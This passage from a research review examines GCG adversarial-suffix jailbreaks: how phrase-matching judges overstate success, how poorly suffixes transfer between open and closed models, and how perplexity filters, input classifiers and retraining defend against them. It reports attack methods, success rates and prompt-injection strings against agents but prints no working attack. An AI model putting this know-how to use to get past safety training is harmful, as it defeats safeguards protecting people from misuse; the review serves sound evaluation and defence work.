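Experimenters must choose how many tokens the target model can generate before they cut it off. Mazeika and colleagues found that this choice alone could change the ASR by up to 30% when they used phrase matching. They considered comparisons between earlier papers "effectively meaningless" because those papers had used different limits.

The ASR fell as replies got longer, and the last row of the invented example suggests why. A longer reply gives a listed phrase more chances to appear, whether in a warning, in a late refusal or by accident. If the experimenter cuts off the answer in that row before its warning, "As an AI" disappears and phrase matching counts a success. The ASR then rises from 60% to 70%, although the model's behavior hasn't changed.

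A short limit on reply length, such as Meade and colleagues' 64 tokens, could instead cause a judge that looks for harmful content to undercount successes, because the reply may end before the harmful part begins. Mazeika and colleagues set the limit at 512 tokens for every model and trained a classifier that depended less on length.

### How much phrase matching overstates success

Mazeika and colleagues compared several judges with human labels on about 600 replies. Phrase matching agreed with the labels 69.9% of the time, a GPT-4 judge from an earlier paper 88.4%, and their own classifier 93.2%. Their labellers used a lenient standard, close to the one in the 2023 paper, and counted a clear attempt as a success even if it contained mistakes.

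They also tested the judges on deliberately awkward cases. When the reply was a harmless paragraph on an unrelated subject, phrase matching was right only 28.2% of the time and counted the rest as successful jailbreaks. It was right on only 45.2% of replies that began with a refusal and then complied. Their classifier scored 98.0% and 95.7% on the same two tests.

Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies to 17 jailbreaks taken from websites and earlier papers. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching scored the replies an average of 0.48 higher than people did. The correlation between its ranking of the jailbreaks and the human ranking was −0.39, so the jailbreaks it ranked highest tended to be ones that people ranked low. According to Souly and colleagues, this happens because jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training often also make its answers worse, so the model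 stops refusing but its answers are of little use.

Part of that gap comes from the definition of success. Souly and colleagues' raters judged how much a reply helped the attacker, while Zou and colleagues required only a reasonable attempt. A muddled attempt to comply could fail the first standard and pass the second. Someone studying whether a suffix stops a model from refusing may prefer the lenient standard, while someone worried about misuse may prefer the strict one. Neither would want to count the stray code or the unrelated paragraphs as successes.

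Later tests of GCG itself had similar results. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked small open models directly and scored the replies with both phrase matching and GPT-4o. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the ASR was 93.3% with phrase matching and 62.6% with GPT-4o. On Llama-3.2-1B, it was 68.7% and 39.9%. They could not use phrase matching on the larger GPT-OSS-20B because it writes out its reasoning and rarely uses the stock phrases when it refuses. Under GPT-4o scoring, its ASR was 4.0%.

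*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) also reports how often models complied with requests that had no suffix. The tests used 50 AdvBench requests and compared phrase matching with scoring by a Qwen3 model that followed Souly and colleagues' instructions.

| ASR (%) | Vicuna-7B, phrase matching | Vicuna-7B, scoring instructions | Llama-2-7B-Chat, phrase matching | Llama-2-7B-Chat, scoring instructions |
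|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 30 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| With GCG | 90 | 34 | 34 | 18 |
| ΔASR (points) | 60 | 10 | 34 | 18 |

GCG had a much larger effect on Vicuna than on Llama 2 when success was counted by phrase matching. Under the stricter judge, the effect is slightly larger on Llama 2. This reversal amounts to four requests, too few to conclude anything about the two models. But it shows that the choice of judge can change which model looks more vulnerable, as well as the general level of the results. That matters because the purpose of a transfer table is to compare models.

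Nguyen and colleagues also scored GCG with a trained classifier, which gave success rates of 36% on Vicuna and 4% on Llama 2. The classifier was about as strict as the scoring instructions for one model and much stricter for the other. No fixed discount can therefore convert a phrase-matching result, including any in the 2023 table, into the rate a better judge would have reported.

### Better judges and repeated attempts

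Newer judges match human labels more often. Mu tested six judges on 400 human-labelled replies to GCG and four other attacks. JADES, which breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each, did best, matching the labels 92.3% of the time. Souly and colleagues' judge matched them 89.5% of the time and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. JADES may have had an advantage because the same researchers created both it and the set of replies, but it also came first on a second set from another group.

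Other findings suggest that automated judges are less reliable. *The Great Pretender* (2026) cites work by Schwinn and colleagues in which model judges did only slightly better than chance on adversarial replies. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) reports that other existing judges, like phrase matching, tend to overestimate the ASR. A judge's measured accuracy depends heavily on which replies the researchers include. Mu's second set left out plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. On that set, only 65% of the replies that the JailbreakBench judge labelled as successes were correctly labelled.

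Phrase matching is still in use. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of 30 phrases as its main measure and also uses a model judge. Phrase matching scores the study's roughly 215,000 replies instantly, for free, and with the same result every time.

A judge's false positives matter more in any-success counts, because one is enough to mark a request as broken. JADES wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed replies in Mu's first set as successes. If a judge with that error rate made its mistakes independently, it would wrongly mark 21% of requests as broken after four failed replies, and 85% after 32.

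Nguyen and colleagues measured how large the combined effect can be without a jailbreak. They sent Llama-2-7B-Chat each of their 50 requests 100 times, unchanged, at a common default temperature, and counted a request as broken if any reply succeeded. The success rate was 0% under every judge with one reply per request, but with 100 replies it rose to 100% under phrase matching and 50% under the scoring instructions. One researcher read the replies and informally estimated 42%, so a large part of the increase was real. Many of the other replies that phrase matching counted as successes were incoherent text that contained no refusal phrase.

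In the 2023 table, the PaLM-2 column is the most exposed to this problem. Its 0.0% for the request alone suggests that the judge seldom counted an ordinary refusal as compliance. But a plain request is unlikely to produce the garbled replies that a suffix can, and phrase matching misclassifies those.

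## Transfer between open models when more families are tested

Experimenters can control the version, system prompt and any filters of an open model, but not of a closed one. Meade and colleagues therefore drew their conclusions from 13 open chat models in eight families. Six are preference-optimised: Llama 2 and Gemma at two sizes each, and two versions of Starling. The other seven are Vicuna and Guanaco at two sizes each, Koala, MPT and OpenChat.

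### The 13-model test

They ran GCG on 21 source sets, each a single model or a group of models, and kept three suffixes from each, 63 in all. Every search used 25 requests and a 20-token suffix, as in 2023, and ran for up to 24 hours, stopping early if the loss fell below a threshold. They used a classifier, Llama Guard, to label replies as harmful or harmless, and reported the main results as ΔASR.

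The main transfer tests used the same 25 requests as the searches, so a suffix had to work on a new model but not on new requests. The 2023 tests on commercial chatbots required both. The main tests were therefore easier to pass, and when a suffix failed them, unfamiliar requests can't have been the reason.

Meade and colleagues first checked that their version of GCG worked by repeating parts of the 2023 paper with its original requests, 500 steps and phrase matching. Their best Vicuna-7B suffix worked on 93% of 100 new requests, close to the 98% reported in 2023, although three suffixes averaged 76%. They also optimised suffixes on two Vicuna and two Guanaco models and tested them on four open models with 388 held-out requests. The success rates were similar to those of 2023, and higher on Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat. Guanaco-7B was one of the source models, but MPT-7B-Chat was not, so the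 suffixes did transfer to it. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5.

The 2023 measurements therefore held up, but they did not extend to most other open models. Meade and colleagues tested suffixes generated on three sets of models that had worked well in 2023: Vicuna-7B alone, the two Vicuna models, and the two Vicuna models with the two Guanaco models. Suffixes from two of the three sets transferred to some extent to MPT-7B-Chat, and those from the Vicuna-only sets transferred to Guanaco-7B. The suffixes failed on OpenChat, which is fine-tuned but not preference-optimised, and did worst on the preference-optimised families.

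On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β, the mean ΔASR was zero. ΔASR has no negative values, so none of the suffixes raised the success rate on these models. The three models also gave no harmful replies to the 25 requests without a suffix. Combining the nine suffixes with the 25 requests gave 225 prompts per model, and Llama Guard found no harmful replies to any of them.

Nine suffixes are a small sample of what GCG can produce. If one search in three yielded a suffix that worked on Llama 2, all nine searches would fail only about 3% of the time. If one search in ten did, all nine would fail 39% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence against frequent transfer from these source sets but weak evidence against occasional transfer. Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG does not reliably find transferable suffixes, not that none exist. The other source sets strengthen their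 case, since even the best of them had almost no effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-β.

### Suffixes from preference-optimised models

Meade and colleagues also tested whether suffixes would transfer better if they were optimised on preference-optimised models instead of Vicuna. They used each of the six preference-optimised models and the three pairs within a family as sources. None of these nine sources produced suffixes that transferred consistently, and suffixes worked on a Llama 2 model only if the search had included that model.

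The most surprising result is that suffixes failed to transfer between Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat, but the evidence is much weaker for transfer from 13B to 7B than for the reverse. Two of the three suffixes from the 13B model drew no harmful reply from that model on any of the 25 requests. Since the average ΔASR was 4 points, the third suffix must have scored 12 points, or three requests out of 25. The test of transfer from 13B to 7B therefore depended on one suffix that barely worked on its own model. The 7B model was easier to attack, so the failure of its suffixes on the 13B model is more informative.

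A transfer rate combines two probabilities that are worth separating. If suffixes that fail on the source never work on the target, then

*P*(works on target) = *P*(works on source) × *P*(works on target | works on source)

The product matters to an attacker who runs one search and tries the result on other models, while the last term matters more to someone studying how alike two models are. Meade and colleagues measured the product, and the first term was often close to zero for source models that were hard to jailbreak.

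More computing power might have raised transfer, since many searches on preference-optimised models had not converged after 24 hours. Meade and colleagues reply that an average attacker would have less computing power than they used. But Zou and colleagues had found that suffixes can overfit to their source models within 500 steps, so a long search could reduce transfer from models that are easy to attack. Early stopping would have limited this, but it's unclear by how much. Meade and colleagues tested only GCG, so their results don't rule out better transfer with another search method.

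### Training method as an explanation

Meade and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the models learned to refuse. They compared Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β with five models that were only fine-tuned, including three they made from the Llama 2 base model, which Meta released without chat training. They trained one of the three on ordinary instructions mixed with 2,000 safety examples, and another on answers that a base model wrote following a short set of human guidelines.

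When Meade and colleagues ran GCG directly on the models, four of the five fine-tuned-only models reached a high ΔASR within the first few steps. The two preference-optimised models took much longer, and their suffixes worked less often. For each target, the researchers also looked for the set of other models whose suffixes transferred best to it. Transfer followed the same pattern as the direct attacks, with Koala and the model trained on safety examples highly vulnerable and the two preference-optimised models almost unaffected.

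This comparison could be misleading if the models also differ in architecture, tokenizer or original training data. Meade and colleagues' third model helps to rule that out. They fine-tuned the Llama 2 base model to imitate Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses, using the same chat template and system message. Averaged over five collections of unsafe requests, the fine-tuned model gave harmful replies 0.2% of the time and Llama-2-7B-Chat 0.0%, yet GCG jailbroke the fine-tuned model within a few steps.

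If Llama 2's resistance came from its base model or its tokenizer, the imitation would have shared it. The resistance must therefore come mainly from Meta's later training, and a model can copy another model's refusals without acquiring its resistance. Results with Vicuna support the same conclusion. Meade and colleagues used Vicuna 1.5, which is also built on the Llama 2 base model, and the suffixes made on it had no effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Liao and Sun also found that suffixes transferred poorly from Vicuna-7B to Llama-2-7B-Chat, both with GCG and with two other methods.

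The imitation experiment does not show that preference optimisation was what made Llama 2 resist suffixes. Mazeika and colleagues note that Meta also trained Llama 2 on the results of several rounds of attacks by people, whereas the imitation model had one pass over a set of single-turn conversations. A model trained only by fine-tuning, but on as many attacks as Llama 2, might also resist suffixes. Meade and colleagues did not test such a model.

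Their system messages complicate the comparison further. Llama 2, Starling and OpenChat all ran with Llama 2's long message, an instruction to avoid harmful, unethical or dangerous content. The messages for Vicuna, Guanaco, Koala and MPT were mainly instructions to give helpful answers. The safety message may explain much of the results for Starling and for OpenChat, the notable fine-tuned-only model that resisted transfer. It can't explain everything, because Gemma resisted without a safety message and the suffixes worked on the three models built from Llama 2's base model despite it.

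Mazeika and colleagues' tests strengthen that suspicion. In HarmBench, OpenChat complied with 50.5% of 200 requests without a suffix, and Starling with 65.0%. Meade and colleagues recorded 0% for both models on their 25 requests. The two studies used different requests and judges, and slightly different versions of OpenChat, but these seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### Preference-optimised models that break easily

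Starling is a version of OpenChat 3.5 that its developers trained further, using reinforcement learning with a reward for helpful and harmless answers. Comparing the two is therefore close to a before-and-after test of preference optimisation. In HarmBench, the extra training made almost no difference. When GCG optimised suffixes on the target model, it succeeded on 85.5% of requests to OpenChat and 89.0% of requests to Starling. With transferred suffixes, it succeeded on 79.1% and 75.0%, respectively. The two models also behaved alike in Meade and colleagues' tests, where both resisted transfer.

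Baichuan 2 is a clearer counterexample because it refuses most plain requests. Its developer filtered the training data, had people attack the model and applied reinforcement learning with a reward for harmlessness. The 7B model complied with 14.0% of plain requests, 64.0% of those with transferred suffixes (a ΔASR of 50 points) and 80.5% of those with suffixes made by running GCG on the model itself. Meade and colleagues themselves confirmed that transferred suffixes also worked on GPT-3.5, another preference-optimised model.

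Preference optimisation isn't necessary for resistance either. Mazeika and colleagues made a model called R2D2 by fine-tuning the base version of Mistral 7B while GCG attacked it. At each round, they used GCG to improve a few attack strings from a pool of 180, then adjusted the model so that those strings were less likely to produce the agreeable opening and more likely to produce a fixed refusal. They used neither reinforcement learning from human feedback nor direct preference optimisation. GCG succeeded on none of the 200 requests to R2D2, compared with 34.5% of those to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and transferred suffixes also failed every time. However, the protection was narrow. TAP, which has another language model keep rewriting the prompt, still succeeded 76.5% of the time.

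Meade and colleagues were right that a model's refusal of plain requests is a poor guide to whether it resists suffixes, and their imitation model is strong evidence that later training makes the difference for Llama 2. But "preference-optimised" is too broad a category to predict which models will resist. Results from R2D2 suggest that training on attack strings can be enough. Training on attacks written by people is a less certain explanation, since both Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 had it and only Llama 2 held up well.

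### Similar robustness within a family

Mazeika and colleagues also used HarmBench, which covers 33 models and defences, to examine the effect of model size. They compared six model families across several attacks and found that success rates changed little with size but a great deal from one family to another. The GCG results on the 200 requests illustrate this, and each figure comes from a search on the model being tested.

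| Family | Sizes tested | ASR with GCG, smallest to largest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7B, 13B, 70B | 34.5, 28.0, 36.0 |
| Orca 2 | 7B, 13B | 56.0, 58.0 |
| Qwen | 7B, 14B | 79.5, 83.5 |
| Baichuan 2 | 7B, 13B | 80.5, 87.0 |
| Koala | 7B, 13B | 82.5, 83.0 |
| Vicuna | 7B, 13B | 90.0, 87.0 |

The rates differ by at most 8 points within a family, but range from 28% to 90% across families. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that training data and methods matter far more than size, which agrees with the imitation experiment. The pattern holds less well when one suffix is used for many requests. That version of the attack succeeded 20.0% of the time on the smallest Llama 2 model and 5.5% of the time on the largest.

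These results are consistent with the failure of suffixes to transfer between Llama 2 models. GCG found new suffixes for each model, so the table shows how hard each one is to break from scratch. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat are about equally robust by this measure, but a suffix that breaks one can still fail on the other.

### Transfer by size within Vicuna and Qwen

In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) compared the 7B, 13B and 33B sizes of Vicuna 1.3. They report that transfer was most successful between models of similar size. With help from the 13B model, attacks on the 33B model lost little of their success, but transfer was poor from 7B to the larger models and from 13B to 7B.

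Hayase and colleagues used one model to guide GCG's shortlist of swaps, then chose from it using the target's own losses. The attacker therefore had to keep querying the target, which isn't necessary when transferring a finished suffix. They counted an attack as successful only if the target produced an exact harmful string, which is much harder than getting it to comply in some way. By that standard, searches against Vicuna-7B succeeded 79.1% of the time when Vicuna-7B itself was used as the guide and 38.8% when the 13B model was used. Finished suffixes transferred between the two models never succeeded in either direction.

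Similarity in size is also a doubtful explanation for the pattern. The 7B and 13B models are closer in size than the 13B and 33B models, in both difference and ratio, yet suffixes transferred better between the second pair. Hayase and colleagues' other description, that the two larger models resemble each other more than either resembles the smallest, fits the results better. Three models are too few to tell whether this is a general effect of scale or a peculiarity of Vicuna-7B.

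In 2026, Hofer and colleagues found transfer across a much larger range of model sizes within the Qwen3 family. They optimised strings on the 4B model to make an AI agent obey instructions planted in its data, then tested them on much larger Qwen3 models.

| ASR (%) | Strings for one task | Strings shared across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
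| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7 | 22.3 |

The shared strings worked less often than strings tailored to one task on the source model but more often on every other model, which fits the idea that tailoring a string to one task also ties it to one model. Even at 235B, the shared strings kept more than 60% of their original success rate. On three of the four closed models from other developers, both kinds of string succeeded less than 2% of the time.

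These rates are hard to compare with Meade and colleagues' zeros for three reasons. The planted instructions asked for actions such as sending an email, which an agent often performs for its user, so the strings had less safety training to overcome. Hofer and colleagues also chose task pairs and searches that had succeeded on the source model, so they measured only the second term of the product above. Some of the success may also not be due to the strings. A plain instruction with no optimised text worked about 25% of the time on Qwen3-4B in a simulated Slack workspace and about 20% in a banking application, though almost never in the other two settings. The experiment is good evidence that strings can still work after a large change in model size within a family, but the transfer rates would probably be lower if the baseline were subtracted.

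### Five models tested against one another

*Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) tests five open models of about 7B parameters, each as both source and target. It ran GCG on 100 AdvBench requests and used GPT-4 to judge the replies. The paper mainly examines whether the optimised text works better before the request or after it, so its transfer table counts a success if either position works. It also reports how much trying the second position raised the success rate, and subtracting that gain gives the rates for ordinary suffixes, kept in the position where they were optimised.

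| ASR (%), by source (rows) and target (columns) | DeepSeek | Qwen2.5 | Mistral | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 11 | 0 | 33 | 0 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5 | 19 | 45 | 34 | 0 | 15 |
| Mistral | 11 | 1 | 94 | 0 | 19 |
| Llama 2 | 20 | 4 | 44 | 40 | 24 |
| Vicuna | 10 | 1 | 34 | 0 | 91 |

When the source and target models differ, transfer rates depend far more on the target than on the source. No suffix from another model worked on Llama 2, and almost none worked on Qwen2.5, although GCG broke each at least 40% of the time when it optimised on that model directly. This confirms Meade and colleagues' result for Llama 2 with a different judge and with source models they had not used.

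The higher figures for Mistral and Vicuna are weaker evidence that suffixes transfer, because Eddoubi and colleagues do not report how often the models complied with the requests alone. In HarmBench, a slightly earlier version of Mistral complied with 46.0% of plain requests, and Vicuna-7B with 21.5%. Nguyen and colleagues' AdvBench tests gave slightly higher rates for Vicuna-7B. The transfer rates of 33% to 44% on Mistral and 15% to 25% on Vicuna are no higher than one might expect without any suffix, so much of the apparent transfer may be ordinary compliance. The zeros for Llama 2 don't have this problem, since compliance without a suffix could only have raised them.

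Suffixes from other models often worked on Vicuna in front of the request when they had failed in their usual position. When success in either position counted, their success rate was 52% to 73%, which was 36 to 49 points higher than in the usual position alone.

Eddoubi and colleagues also optimised text to go in front of the request. In that position, text from the four other models worked on Vicuna between 48% and 54% of the time. The similar rates across such different source models suggest that Vicuna may be vulnerable to almost any odd text placed before a request, and a test with random text would help to settle this. On Llama 2, text from the other models succeeded at most 1% of the time, even with both positions allowed.

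## Transfer to closed models from 2023 to 2026

A transfer rate for a closed model applies to one snapshot tested in one way. Rates from different studies can't show how a model changed, because the suffixes, requests and judges differ too. On the same snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo, Mazeika and colleagues measured a success rate of 21%, while Wang and colleagues measured 3% and 1% with suffixes from two different source models. Each of these studies also tested several snapshots by a single method, so comparisons within each study are more informative. The rates below are for ordinary GCG unless stated otherwise. Reported rates are much higher for later methods such as AmpleGCG and IRIS.

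### Eight closed models in HarmBench

For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues optimised suffixes jointly on two sizes of Vicuna and two of Llama 2, then tested them on eight closed models. They report the share of all attempts that succeeded, whereas the headline figures of 2023 counted a request as a success if any attempt at it worked. The table gives the results for the benchmark's 200 standard requests, which need no accompanying text.

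| Target | Request alone (%) | With suffix (%) | ΔASR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 0613 | 16.5 | 45.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 | 35.0 | 55.8 | 20.8 |
| GPT-4 0613 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo 1106 | 7.0 | 21.0 | 14.0 |
| Claude 1 | 1.5 | 11.0 | 9.5 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini Pro | 11.5 | 15.6 | 4.1 |

The 0613 versions date from June 2023, the month before Zou and colleagues published their attack, and the 1106 versions from November, when OpenAI had known about it for months. If OpenAI had found a general defence by then, the suffixes should have succeeded less often on the later versions.

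On GPT-3.5, whether the suffixes worked better on the November snapshot than on the June one depends on the measure. The raw success rate rose by 10 points, but the ΔASR fell by 8 because the November snapshot complied with twice as many plain requests, which also left fewer refusals for the suffixes to overturn. As a share of the requests that each snapshot refused without a suffix, the gain barely changed, from 35% in June to 32% in November. On GPT-4, the suffixes did better on the later snapshot by every measure.

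Adding a suffix can also make a model less likely to comply. HarmBench has another 100 requests that come with supporting text, such as a description of the intended victim. GPT-4 0613 complied with 52.0% of these without a suffix and 47.5% with one. For GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106, the figures were 62.0% and 54.5%.

No attack in the benchmark succeeded on more than 2.5% of the standard requests to either Claude 2 or Claude 2.1, so their resistance to suffixes may have been part of a more general resistance. It may also have come from filters outside the models. Mazeika and colleagues note that the APIs for Claude and Gemini include filters that users can't remove, while OpenAI's, as far as they knew, returned the model's output unfiltered. The results for Claude and Gemini therefore measure each model together with its filters.

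In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues left out the March 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used in the 2023 transfer tests, because OpenAI had not guaranteed to keep them available after June 2024. HarmBench therefore doesn't link the original any-success rates of 86.6% and 46.9% to later results.

### Snapshots up to May 2024

Wang and colleagues' tests continue into 2024. They tried suffixes from two open models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mixtral-8x7B, on closed models with the temperature set to 0. The table gives their results for ordinary GCG, the baseline for their own method.

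| ASR (%) | Llama 2 suffixes, GPT-4 as judge | Llama 2 suffixes, phrase matching | Mixtral suffixes, GPT-4 as judge | Mixtral suffixes, phrase matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 0613 | 40 | 49 | 11 | 19 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 | 74 | 82 | 45 | 56 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 0125 | 82 | 87 | 43 | 55 |
| GPT-4 Turbo 1106 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini Pro | 15 | 24 | 5 | 7 |
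| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 12 | 0 | 6 |

Between June and November 2023, the success rate on GPT-3.5 rose by 34 points with both sets of suffixes. Wang and colleagues do not report how often these snapshots complied with plain requests. In HarmBench, compliance with plain requests rose by 18.5 points over the same period, which probably explains a good part of the increase. Still, neither study gives any sign that OpenAI had made GPT-3.5 resistant to new suffixes by January 2024, when it released the 0125 snapshot.

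Wang and colleagues write that their method works consistently on models released before 25 January 2024 and poorly on the latest ones. The date is misleading because GPT-4 Turbo came out earlier, in November 2023, yet ordinary GCG succeeded on it at most 3% of the time and their own method only 4%. GPT-3.5 remained easy to attack two months later. The difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was much larger than any difference between snapshots of GPT-3.5.

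Transfer also depended on the source model. Suffixes from Llama 2 did better than those from Mixtral on all three snapshots of GPT-3.5, by 29 to 39 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that suffixes that can break a more resistant model also transfer better. Meade and colleagues' results on open models are evidence against this, since their suffixes from Llama 2 did not transfer consistently to any other model.

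Suffixes from Llama-2-7B-Chat initially succeeded 15% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google updated the API on 14 May 2024, and when Wang and colleagues repeated the test four days later, the rate was 0%. The model's public name, which ended in "latest", had not changed. Phrase matching still counted 12% of the replies to ordinary GCG as successes, so some replies contained no stock refusal but gave no real help. Wang and colleagues could not tell what had changed.

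### What the companies said and what they could have changed

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic knew of the attack before Zou and colleagues published it. Will Knight (2023) reported in Wired, in *A New Attack Impacts Major AI Chatbots*, that each company had introduced blocks against the exploits in the paper but had not worked out how to stop such attacks in general. Zico Kolter, one of Zou's colleagues, sent Wired new strings that worked on ChatGPT and Bard.

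The companies' statements to the press were vaguer and consistent with several different changes. OpenAI said it was working to make its models more robust. Google said it had built guardrails into Bard and would keep improving them. Anthropic said it was experimenting with stronger guardrails in its models and investigating additional layers of defence.

The easiest defense for a provider is to compare each message with a list of published suffixes and refuse any that match. This doesn't require changing the model, but a new run of GCG produces a string that isn't on the list.

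A provider can also reject improbable text. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | the tokens before it))

*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) proposes a method for writing readable jailbreaks. In its tests on Vicuna-7B, AdvBench requests had an average perplexity of 27, which means that the model gave each token a probability of about 1 in 27, on a geometric average. The method's own prompts had perplexities in the same range, while those from GCG were about 30 times as high. A perplexity filter therefore catches most GCG suffixes, including new ones, but misses jailbreaks in ordinary prose. It may also reject harmless messages that contain code or unusual names.

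An input classifier is a separate model that checks whether a message is harmful. It can detect a dangerous request with or without a suffix, although a suffix might make the classifier fail too. Some providers also run a classifier on the reply.

The remaining options change the model itself. Developers can give an existing model more safety training, perhaps using known suffixes as examples, or replace it with a new model. A new model may resist old suffixes because its developer trained it to, or because it differs from its predecessor in ways unrelated to safety.

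Tests on open models show how much filters and classifiers can protect a model without changing it. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares its defence with many others. The table gives some of its results for Vicuna-13B, attacked with GCG and with AutoDAN, a method that evolves readable prompts.

| Defence | ASR with GCG (%) | ASR with AutoDAN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 49 |
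| Perplexity filter | 9 | 49 |
| Llama Guard checks the prompt | 25 | 33 |
| WildGuard checks the prompt | 0 | 0 |

Vicuna itself did not change. If it were a closed product, a user who ran only GCG would see the success rate fall from 71% to 9% and might conclude that the developer had trained the model to resist suffixes. A user who also tried AutoDAN would have reason to suspect a perplexity filter.

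### Telling a patched string from a more robust model

Outsiders can seldom run enough tests to identify what a provider changed. They see a refusal or an error message that several different measures could produce. A provider may also introduce a filter and a new model snapshot in the same week, then withdraw the old snapshot, which prevents anyone from repeating the earlier test.

Certain combinations of tests would still be informative. The following table gives the results one would expect if a provider made a single change.

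| Change | Published suffix | New suffix from the same search method | Harmless request with a published suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block on known strings | Fails | Still works | Blocked |
| Perplexity filter | Fails | Usually fails | Blocked |
| Input classifier | Usually fails | Usually fails | Answered |
| Safety training on known suffixes | Fails | May still work | Usually answered |
| New model | May fail | May fail | Usually answered |

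The changes in the last two rows are the hardest to tell apart because a new model has usually had new safety training as well. In practice, changes also occur together, which makes the expected results less reliable.

HarmBench's results for handwritten jailbreaks come close to showing that GPT-3.5 was patched against known jailbreak text. Mazeika and colleagues inserted their requests into a fixed set of templates already shared online, similar to the "Do Anything Now" prompts. The success rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 25.9% in the June 2023 snapshot to 2.7% in the November one. Over the same period, compliance with plain requests more than doubled, to 35.0%, so by November putting a request into one of these templates made it far less likely to work.

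General robustness can't explain that, so the model or a filter in front of it must have reacted to the templates themselves. Mazeika and colleagues believed that OpenAI's API had no filter, which makes training the likelier cause. The GCG suffixes came from a new search, and their success rate rose on the same snapshot.

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, a study of how to combine defences, Luo and Han (2026) tested three persona templates on GPT-4o, including "Do Anything Now". None of the templates worked in five attempts at each request, while plain requests worked 7% of the time. Luo and Han suggest that developers have trained recent models against fixed personas.

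A cleaner test of suffixes would begin before the provider knew about them. Researchers would generate a large batch with one search method and randomly divide it in half. They would test one half on the closed model and report it to the provider. They would keep the other half secret and not send it to the API, since the provider may record what users send. After the next update, they would test both halves. The secret half needs no test before the update because random division makes the two halves equally effective on average.

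Let *a*₀ be the success rate of the reported half before the update, *a*₁ its rate afterwards, and *b*₁ the rate of the secret half afterwards. The total fall is then

*a*₀ − *a*₁ = (*a*₀ − *b*₁) + (*b*₁ − *a*₁)

The drop in the success rate of suffixes kept secret from the provider measures how much the update weakened suffixes it had never seen. Any further drop for the reported suffixes measures the extra loss for those it knew about. Suppose both halves worked 50% of the time before the update, and the reported half works 5% of the time afterwards. If the secret half still works 45% of the time, 40 of the 45 points lost by the reported half come from a patch on known strings. If the secret half's rate falls to 8%, a more general change accounts for 42 of those points.

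Even a general fall in transfer doesn't necessarily mean that the new model is robust, because all the suffixes in this test come from the same source models, and the new model may only have become less like them. Checking whether it is robust requires searching for suffixes on the new model itself. Outsiders can't run GCG on a closed model, but Du and colleagues ran the equivalent test on open ones.

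### Old suffixes on a retrained model

TrapSuffix, a defence by Du and colleagues, fine-tunes a model by adding a small set of corrections, about 16 megabytes on average, while leaving the original weights fixed. The training steers any later suffix search towards a chosen set of rare "trap" tokens. A search that follows these tokens should either get stuck or produce a suffix with a recognisable mark. Du and colleagues applied the defence to Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B.

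They then tested the defended versions with suffixes optimised on the original models, using an attack called Transfer, which drops some of GCG's constraints so that its suffixes carry over better. The suffixes had succeeded on 89%, 38% and 81% of requests to the original models, respectively, but never worked on the defended versions. Each defended model had the same architecture, tokenizer and underlying weights as its original, so a fairly small update can be enough to disable every old suffix.

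Du and colleagues count a jailbreak as a success only if its suffix contains no trap tokens, because they can trace suffixes that contain them. This rule alone could produce zeros, but it probably doesn't explain this one. There was no reason for suffixes made on the original models to contain trap tokens, and Du and colleagues list those suffixes as untraceable.

The rule does explain another success rate of zero in the same experiment, which Du and colleagues reported for the Transfer attack run directly on the defended models. But their table of traced suffixes lists 91 real jailbreaks from this attack, all of which contained a trap. With 100 requests to each of three models, that is a success rate of about 30%, compared with 69% on the original models.

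| Jailbreaks out of 300 requests, traced or not | Original models | Defended models |
|---|---|---|
| New search with GCG | 106 | 9 |
| New search with Transfer | 208 | 91 |

The training made the defended models much harder to attack with GCG and moderately harder to attack with Transfer, but a researcher who had tried only the old suffixes would have concluded that the models were immune. It is easy to make the same mistake when old suffixes stop working on a new snapshot of a closed model, and nobody outside the company can check by running a gradient-based attack on the new snapshot.

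Du and colleagues attribute the sharp drop in the old suffixes' success to the corrections, but they compared only the original models and the TrapSuffix versions. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data might have had a similar effect. Testing a version trained that way would show whether it takes a deliberate defence to disable old suffixes or whether they stop working whenever a model changes. This matters for closed models because their developers retrain them for many reasons.

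### Models released in 2024 and 2025

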